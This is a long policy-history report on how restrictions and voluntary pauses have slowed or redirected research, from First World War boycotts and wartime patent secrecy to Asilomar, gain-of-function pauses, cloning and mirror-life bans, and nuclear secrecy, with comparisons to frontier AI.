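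After 1914 the biochemists published about 33 per cent fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison with biologists. Italian physicists depended even more on enemy research, and their output fell by an estimated 55 per cent relative to scientists who had relied only on work from their own country. Scientists cut off from the other side also produced less work of the kind that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

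War disrupts research in many other ways, but the estimates changed little when Iaria and colleagues accounted for war deaths and fighting on a country's territory, or left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war as often as expected, so they were not simply refusing to cite their enemies and had probably not seen the new papers.

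Most of the damage came from losing a small number of papers. The estimated loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The most productive scientists also lost the most output. A government that withheld only a few central results might therefore slow its rivals considerably, though it would have to recognise those results at the time, without the century of citations that Iaria and colleagues used to identify the top papers.

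By 1930 the two sides' research was as similar as it had been before the war, but the affected scientists' output had not recovered. This does not show that biochemistry as a whole was still 33 per cent behind, because the study left out everyone appointed after 1914. Younger biochemists who trained once the journals were arriving again may have caught up.

From July 1940, the United States Patent Office could withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. At first, applicants who disobeyed could only lose their patent rights, but a law passed a year later added up to two years in prison. During the Second World War, the office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. At the end of November 1945, it lifted nearly all the orders still in force. The main exception was nuclear energy, which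 Gross (2022) excluded from his study of the policy, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

Because most of the secrecy orders ended together, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive later citations than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original. Gross interprets this as evidence that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions before inventors took up the ideas again. He found no such effect for firms with government research contracts, which could ask permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

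The orders also kept products off the market for a time. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between them and terms from other patents. The same method applied to books suggests that the secrecy worked, since terms from secret patents became much more common there once the orders ended in 1945.

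The effect on firms' choice of research areas lasted longer. The larger the share of a firm's wartime applications that the Patent Office sealed, the less likely the firm was to patent in the same area afterwards, at least until 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts changed their patenting most. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing in those areas or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they invented less, because large firms changed less even though they are better able to protect inventions without patents.

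That fifteen-year effect does not clearly show that a temporary restriction has lasting consequences, because Congress gave the Patent Office similar powers in peacetime in 1951. A firm that had lost patents to secrecy orders in 1943 still had a reason to avoid the area in 1955. The study also does not measure whether the work moved abroad. The orders forbade inventors to file the same invention in other countries without permission, and some wartime contractors worried that foreign companies would reach the market first.

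Companies can restrict research too. In the late 1990s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private firm, Celera, were both sequencing (reading the DNA of) human genes. If Celera sequenced a gene first, it limited how scientists elsewhere could use the data, according to *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The limits ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, at most two years later.

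Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared genes that Celera had controlled with genes that had always been public. She estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, and concluded that the effect persisted after the genes became public. In 2019, however, she and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had no large effect on later research. Patents make a sequence public, so the harm in the Celera case may have come from the terms on which scientists could use the data rather than from ownership itself.

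The Celera study is better evidence that restrictions redirect research than that they slow it. A scientist who disliked the company's terms could work on a public gene instead, so some of the research missing from Celera's genes may have gone to the genes Williams compared them with. Genetics as a whole could have advanced almost as fast as before. Moving to another country would not have helped much, because the restrictions applied to the data wherever the scientist worked.

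### From lost output to delay

A field can return to its normal rate of work without catching up on the work it missed. Even if American stem-cell scientists were publishing at the expected rate in 2007, they had not made up for the papers missing from the previous six years. To estimate a delay, one has to add up the missing work.

Suppose a country does half the world's work in a field and loses 35 per cent of its output for three years. The field loses 0.5 × 0.35 × 3, or about 0.53 years of normal work, so it reaches any given result about half a year late unless other countries do more. A share of half is realistic for stem cells, since American and foreign scientists wrote similar numbers of follow-up papers before 2001.

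The next table varies these assumptions for a restriction that lasts three years.

| Share of the world's work restricted | Output lost there | Increase elsewhere | Delay to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | none | 6 months |
| 50% | 35% | 10% | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | none |
| 50% | 100% | none | 18 months |
| 100% | 35% | not possible | 13 months |
| 100% | 100% | not possible | 36 months |

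If a country does half the field's work and stops for three years, it delays the field by at most a year and a half. Extra work in other countries quickly reduces that delay. Export controls on AI chips also restrict only some countries, so an estimate of their effect on the whole field would have to include what the unrestricted countries do.

Using the yearly stem-cell estimates instead of the 35 per cent figure gives a longer delay. The shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.9 years of American work, or 1.4 years of the whole field's work if Americans did half of it. The delay to the field would be shorter if foreign laboratories expanded because of the American policy.

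The calculation treats every unit of work as equally useful. Some of the lost projects would have duplicated projects elsewhere, which shortens the true delay. The delay is longer if the restricted country has the best laboratories, as the wartime results on the top 1 per cent of research suggest.

The length of a delay also depends on why the field is growing. If each discovery makes the next one possible, a field that loses six months stays six months behind, however fast it grows. If it grows because funding rises every year, it can make up the missing work sooner. When rising funding would increase output by 50% a year anyway, the six-month delay in the first row shrinks to about three months.

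Papers, citations and patents are imperfect measures of progress. One important experiment may matter more than a hundred routine papers, and a company may make progress that it never publishes or patents. Unpublished progress would be an especially serious problem for measuring frontier AI, where companies publish only part of what they learn.

The last two rows of the table also go beyond what the studies observed. Bush's policy applied to one country's federal grants, the boycott left neutral scientists free to read research from both sides, the secrecy orders covered only applications to the American patent office, and Celera controlled only some genes. None of these restrictions was meant to end research in its field. Scientists who expect a restriction to end have a reason to keep their skills and equipment ready, as Harvard did when it built separate laboratories. If they thought a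 field was closed permanently, many would probably retrain, and restarting it would then take longer than these studies suggest.

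## Pauses and bans in the life sciences

Economists have mostly measured the effects of restrictions that governments and firms imposed for reasons other than danger. Biologists have also stopped particular experiments because they feared what might be produced, or because their governments thought the result would be morally wrong. Most of these cases have no comparison group, but they show who managed to stop, for how long, and what they lost by stopping.

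### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, usually a bacterium, which then copied it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

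In April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists, including David Baltimore and James Watson, and in July they published a letter asking their colleagues to hold off too. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, they were worried about experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Most other work with the spliced material, called recombinant DNA, could continue. Nobody had the power to enforce the request. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause.

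The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated danger. They wanted the riskier experiments done in sealed laboratories, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Private companies were free to ignore them, though most promised to comply.

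Scientists followed these guidelines less strictly than they had followed the pause. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1978 a Harvard team took its own insulin experiments to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the American rules required stricter containment than Harvard had. The experiments there failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists working with the company Genentech won the race by building the human gene chemically, a method the guidelines restricted much less. In this race, the rules seem to have favoured one method over another without causing much delay.

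By then the danger looked smaller. Government scientists had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from special containment. NIH funded research and wrote the rules, and it also paid to find out whether the rules were necessary, whereas the Surgeon General's inquiry into leaded petrol had led to little independent research. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing what remains of the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards but has looser requirements for low-risk work.

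Critics have complained ever since that the scientists kept the discussion narrow to stay in charge. Baltimore said at the start of the Asilomar meeting that it would not deal with biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that biologists kept wider questions about the use of recombinant DNA off the agenda by treating it as a problem of laboratory safety. The biologists also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause.

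The criticism is partly fair, since many of the scientists feared that Congress would write the rules if they did not. But 150 people could agree in four days partly because the question was narrow. When outsiders took part, they reached much the same answer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended a few extra precautions, and the council allowed the work to resume early the next year.

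### Viruses that spread more easily

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that virologists use the term "gain of function" for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversy is about the small part of this research that makes dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Other scientists feared that the viruses might escape, or that somebody might copy the methods.

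In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, and nobody is thought to have broken it. The pause delayed further experiments, but Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams published the results of their first ones in full during that year.

The American government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. The White House stopped funding experiments that scientists could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such projects one by one. In 2019 it approved more work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

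Whether anyone broke the second pause depends on what it covered. In 2016 NIH decided that it did not apply to a bat coronavirus project that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, ran with a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had been slow to report that one of the project's engineered viruses made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. Critics said the pause had forbidden this research, while NIH maintained that the work had never met the pause's definition.

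President Trump ordered a third and much broader stop in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that his order came one day before a new oversight policy was to take effect, and that universities had already prepared for that policy. He suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The new policy is dated July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

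The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread, letting it infect new kinds of host, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must first review any other project that could lead to such an outcome. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and reads it as prohibiting the ferret experiments.

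The American Society for Microbiology objects that the forbidden categories are so broad that the ban will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer laboratories. The two sides may never agree. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, whose authors were founding members of the government's biosecurity advisory board, says that well-informed people on each side of the flu debate could not settle it because weighing risks against benefits is a question of values. The paper proposes requiring scientists to answer a list of questions before a dangerous experiment, starting with whether it addresses a significant threat to humanity.

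The policy also partly addresses Baltimore's argument that nobody can predict basic research well enough to know what to forbid. If an experiment unexpectedly proves to be of a forbidden kind, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Officials therefore don't have to foresee every result, but they must trust scientists to recognise and admit what they have made. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

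The largest gap is privately funded research. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. A university that takes federal life-science money must report dangerous work even when someone else funds it, but the government only encourages institutions that take no such money to follow similar procedures.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Governments soon began to ban reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Nineteen European countries signed an agreement against it in January 1998. Japan passed a law against it in 2000 and Britain did so in 2001, both with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own. Members of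 Congress could not agree on whether a bill should outlaw only cloned births or also the cloning of embryos for research.

The same disagreement prevented a world treaty. France and Germany proposed one against reproductive cloning in 2001, and nearly every government supported that ban, but the United States and others wanted it to cover the cloning of embryos for research as well. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

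The ban on human cloning is a patchwork of national laws with gaps, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, claimed in December 2002 to have produced one but never provided any evidence. Some people describe cloning as the rare international ban that has worked, as participants did at a meeting of Japanese cell scientists described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026).

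Scientists gave up little. British researchers could still clone embryos for research under licence. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into something like embryonic stem cells, and a year later the method worked with human cells, which removed much of the reason to clone embryos.

It is hard to tell how much the laws contributed, because cloning is so dangerous that few doctors would attempt it with women even if it were legal. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. Chinese scientists who announced the cloning of two monkeys in 2018 had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers.

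Barnett and colleagues' explanation that cloning offers no quick advantage is convincing for states. A government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait about 25 years for the clones to finish their studies, and they might not choose physics. The explanation is less convincing for private customers. Companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000, so some people would probably pay for a cloned child if a clinic offered one. The case therefore suggests that bans can hold against private demand when no powerful state wants the technology, but it does not show what would happen if one did.

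### Heritable genome editing

Biologists returned to the question of human heredity, which Asilomar had left out, once they had CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA. Doctors can use it to treat one patient, but if they edit an embryo, the resulting person's descendants may also inherit the change. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, and Baltimore chaired the organising committee. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in the clinic until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos, and they provided no means of enforcement.

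The norm held for less than three years. At the second summit, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Their father had the virus, but doctors already had reliable ways to keep it from reaching a child. Several American scientists had known something about the plan, and none had made it public.

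Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, according to BioNews. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Since then nobody has credibly announced another such birth, apart from a third child from He Jiankui's experiment. A norm without a penalty stopped most scientists, but a single exception was enough for the experiment to happen. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, made worse because the prospect of fame gave him a personal reason to go ahead.

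In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, asked governments for a fixed moratorium on heritable human genome editing, lasting perhaps five years. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other organisations asked for ten years. ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: scientists cannot yet show that the method is safe, other therapies could serve most of its uses, and the world has not agreed on the ethics. The three organisations repeated the call that November in response to companies that wanted to go ahead (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

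Undark (2026) names three such companies, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had disclosed its target diseases, and that both planned to use newer tools than He Jiankui's. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after about four months, before it had produced much. Its co-founder Cathy Tie says in WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* that she will start another company to do some of the same work faster. Preventive has $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI.

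American law currently stops start-ups from implanting edited embryos. Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications to do so, but it has to renew this ban every year, and a company could move to a country without one. The start-ups do not need government grants, so public funders have little influence over them.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants and keep spreading.

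Warnings about mirror organisms appeared long before anyone acted on them. In *Opening remarks*, James Smith (2025), who helps to run a fund devoted to the problem, cites a 1992 letter in *Science* which warned that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and a similar warning in *WIRED* in 2010. Yet *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes how attractive the idea of mirror bacteria was to some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists who met in February 2019 to find bold ideas for the National Science Foundation to fund. They chose it as a leading candidate.

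*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. The 38 biologists who wrote it included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to make mirror organisms themselves. The accompanying technical report is 299 pages long (Zimmer 2024). Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards mirror cells until she became convinced of the danger, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

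The scientists who called for a halt to mirror life did so early. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports their estimate that the capability was at least a decade away and would need large investments. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They gave up a distant goal, and few of them had to close a laboratory or stop treating a patient.

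According to the news site ECOticias, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy then said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. A footnote in the July 2026 American policy on dangerous research bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, because rules on the underlying technologies would take longer to negotiate.

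In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND argue for going further. They reason that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, in which case a rule that requires scientists to stop when they see a dangerous result, like the one for viruses, would come too late. They want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it, and to work with China on preventing it. In the terms of the race models, they think holding back is best whatever the rival does, because a mirror organism would threaten its makers too. They admit that some governments might wrongly believe they could control such an organism as a weapon.

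Some specialists do not accept the warning. At the Japanese meeting, which Fujiwara helped to organise, most participants saw no objection to creating mirror cells that scientists could control, such as artificial cells too fragile to live outside a laboratory. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed a widely used kit for making proteins without living cells, thought the research should proceed if containment could guarantee safety. At a second meeting, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa estimated that an escaped mirror bacterium without some of the nutrients it needed would probably die out before it could evolve ways to make them. His argument is weaker for an organism designed to survive.

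Fujiwara and colleagues also report that most researchers resisted drawing a "red line" when they thought it might restrict their own work. This may be the hardest part of the problem. The most likely route to a mirror cell is to build an ordinary cell from scratch and then repeat the process with mirror parts, and nobody has paused work on the ordinary cell. In May 2026 an alliance of more than 100 Asian laboratories published a ten-year plan to make an artificial cell that can grow and divide, according to Qazinform's *Asia unveils 10-year roadmap for artificial life research*. The alliance's leader, Liu Chenli, signed the 2024 warning. One speaker in Japan, Daisuke Kiga, proposed controlling the synthesis of mirror genes instead, since companies already screen orders for ordinary DNA.

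Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives the 2024 signatories too much credit by saying they halted progress in the field. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria, but nobody could have finished one yet. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. The real test of scientists' restraint will come when a laboratory can build a mirror cell with a few years' work.

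### Comparing the cases

| Restraint | Who decided | Enforcement | How long it has held | Known breaches | What scientists gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg's group, then the Asilomar meeting | Peer pressure, then NIH grants | 7 months, then rules that NIH soon relaxed | None in the pause, a few under the rules | Months of work on a few kinds of experiment, longer for tumour viruses |
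| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 researchers | Peer pressure | 1 year | None | Follow-up experiments |
| Flu, SARS and MERS, 2014 | White House | Federal grants | 3 years | Disputed | 11 projects, for up to 3 years |
| Dangerous gain of function, 2025 | President | Federal grants, loss of eligibility | Still in force | None known | A broad class of publicly funded research |
| Reproductive cloning, from the 1990s | National governments | Criminal law | More than 25 years | None proven | Very little |
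| Heritable editing, 2015 | Scientific academies, then governments | Peer pressure, then law | Under 3 years, then no new births announced outside He's experiment | He Jiankui | Clinical use |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists, then funders | Peer pressure, grants | About 2 years, before anyone could do it | None known | A long-term goal |

Restraint seems to have lasted longest where scientists had least to gain by ending it. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA research, which was expected to lead to new drugs and a new industry, within a year. Most of them had nothing to gain from reproductive cloning, and they have not pursued it for a generation. Five cases cannot prove this pattern, particularly as criminal law also backed the cloning ban, but it supports Barnett and colleagues on one point. They say a technology is impossible to stop when it offers a state or company an overwhelming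 advantage within a few years, and none of these fields did.

AI is the opposite of cloning on this point. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas lists features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies, such as a long and uncertain path to the goal with nothing to sell along the way. He finds these features weak or absent in AI. Frontier companies sell each model while they build the next. Mirror biology may also start to yield products along the way. At the Japanese meeting, a scientist from a biotechnology company expected a mirror version of the protein-making kit to go on sale if customers wanted it, though probably only to approved buyers.

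AI also lacks a shared funder. NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules because most of the laboratories depended on its grants. Frontier AI companies are more like the embryo-editing start-ups, which get their money from investors.

Frontier AI is easier to pause than embryo editing in one respect, because few companies could train a frontier model. Many fertility clinics and university laboratories have the skills to edit an embryo, and He Jiankui needed only a small team and cheap materials. The 2012 pause in flu research was also easier to arrange because few people were involved. The 39 who agreed among themselves to pause included the leaders of the field.

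The life-science rules that have been easiest to apply also concern a definite act. Doctors and judges know what it means to implant a cloned or edited embryo, and a ban on doing so still lets scientists study embryos in the laboratory. The definition of dangerous virus research, by contrast, has caused trouble for more than a decade. A limit on the size of AI training runs would be more like the ban on implanting embryos.

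Finally, some respected AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also ask for restraint. But Berg, Fouchier and Adamala ran their own laboratories and could stop the work they were worried about, while most scientists at the AI frontier are employees. Adamala's laboratory stopped trying to make mirror cells when she changed her mind about them, but Google went on building AI after Hinton resigned.

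## Restraint in weapons, energy and climate engineering

Unlike the restricted experiments in the life sciences, nuclear fission seemed likely to give states a decisive weapon and companies a vast market. People have tried to restrain it at nearly every stage, from the first experiments to finished power stations.

### Secrecy about fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission. If a neutron broke up an atom and released two more neutrons, those could break up two more atoms, and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction would not work.

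Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot that they might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard, without mentioning secrecy.

Szilard's plan nevertheless came close to working, as Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret*. In March 1939 the teams at Columbia and in Paris both found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish who had made the discovery first, but asked it not to print them yet. Under the plan, friendly laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A rival group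 in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted that the plan could succeed.

Joliot refused because he believed in open science and, like his colleagues, thought a bomb was many years away. They also expected somebody else to publish first, which could have cost them funding for their research on nuclear power. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Germany wrote to two government departments about uranium, and a British physicist warned his own government. Joliot's laboratory had undone an agreement that nearly all the others accepted. But the French had heard of the plan only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

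American physicists tried again in 1940, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which decided whether they could appear. No law required this. According to the official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the arrangement was very successful and was still nominally in force in June 1945. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the withheld research.

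Withholding one scientific result may have affected the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep this secret, and Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when a senior colleague asked too. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it would not work, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Some historians give secrecy less credit, because other German scientists traced the error to impurities and army officials judged pure carbon too expensive.

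Scientists are more likely to notice when a whole field stops publishing than when a single measurement is missing, which is a reason to keep secrets few. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for recent articles on fission and found that British, American and German scientists had apparently published nothing for two years. According to Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin that both sides must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed one too. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had already reported on British and American plans soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date the order to resume Soviet uranium research to 28 September 1942, after both warnings, so nobody can say how much the missing articles contributed to it.

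### Los Alamos after Germany's defeat

Many scientists went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942. Late in 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the laboratory tested its bomb in July.

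In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. Most often they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. The government had never been concerned only with Germany. The committee that oversaw the project had discussed using the bomb against the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943.

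In May 1945 Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey met James Byrnes, the president's adviser on the bomb, to try to change the government's plans. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Byrnes saw the weapon as a way to appease Congress and intimidate Stalin. In June, Szilard helped to draft the Franck Report, in which scientists on the project urged a demonstration of the bomb. Neither effort changed the outcome. By then the government had spent nearly $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, which gave the project momentum in Thomas Hughes's sense, and work continued even after the defeat of Germany, the rival that had prompted it.

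### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, and three months later he renounced toxin weapons too. The country had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over very large areas.

Nixon's advisers gave him practical reasons to give up biological weapons. They argued that germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks on the United States. An American programme would also show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This last reason applies mainly to a country that is already the strongest, because the spread of such a weapon would reduce its advantage.

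The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it existed.

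Some Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating as well, and without inspectors the Americans had no good way to prove that they weren't. This is the trust dilemma from the race models, under a treaty that gave each side almost no chance of catching the other cheating.

The American renunciation still counts against the argument from rivalry. The United States gave up a working weapon before any treaty required it, and did not resume its programme when it learned that its main rival had built the largest in history. Nuclear weapons made this restraint much easier, because Nixon could threaten to answer a germ attack with something worse. A state without them would have taken a larger risk by doing the same.

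### Limits on nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their example of a technology that states could not resist. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Matthijs Maas, in an essay for Verfassungsblog, counts 31 to 38 national programmes that governments undertook or at least considered, and says they abandoned most of them. If nine of these programmes produced arsenals that still exist, 71 to 76 per cent did not.

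Not all of those governments chose to stop. Israeli aircraft destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end their work. But Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil gave up programmes of their own, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many of the countries that stopped could expect American protection. No great power has given up its nuclear weapons, and the countries leading AI development are more like the great powers than like the countries that stopped.

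The great powers have accepted limits on nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. This greatly reduced fallout, but most testing moved underground, and the United States conducted more than half of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never taken effect, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test in the first 25 years of this century. A norm can restrain states for decades without a treaty in force, particularly when the leading powers have already done the tests they most needed.

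They also left the largest bombs unbuilt. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, half the power its design allowed, and nobody has tested a larger one. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, had wanted to design one of 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

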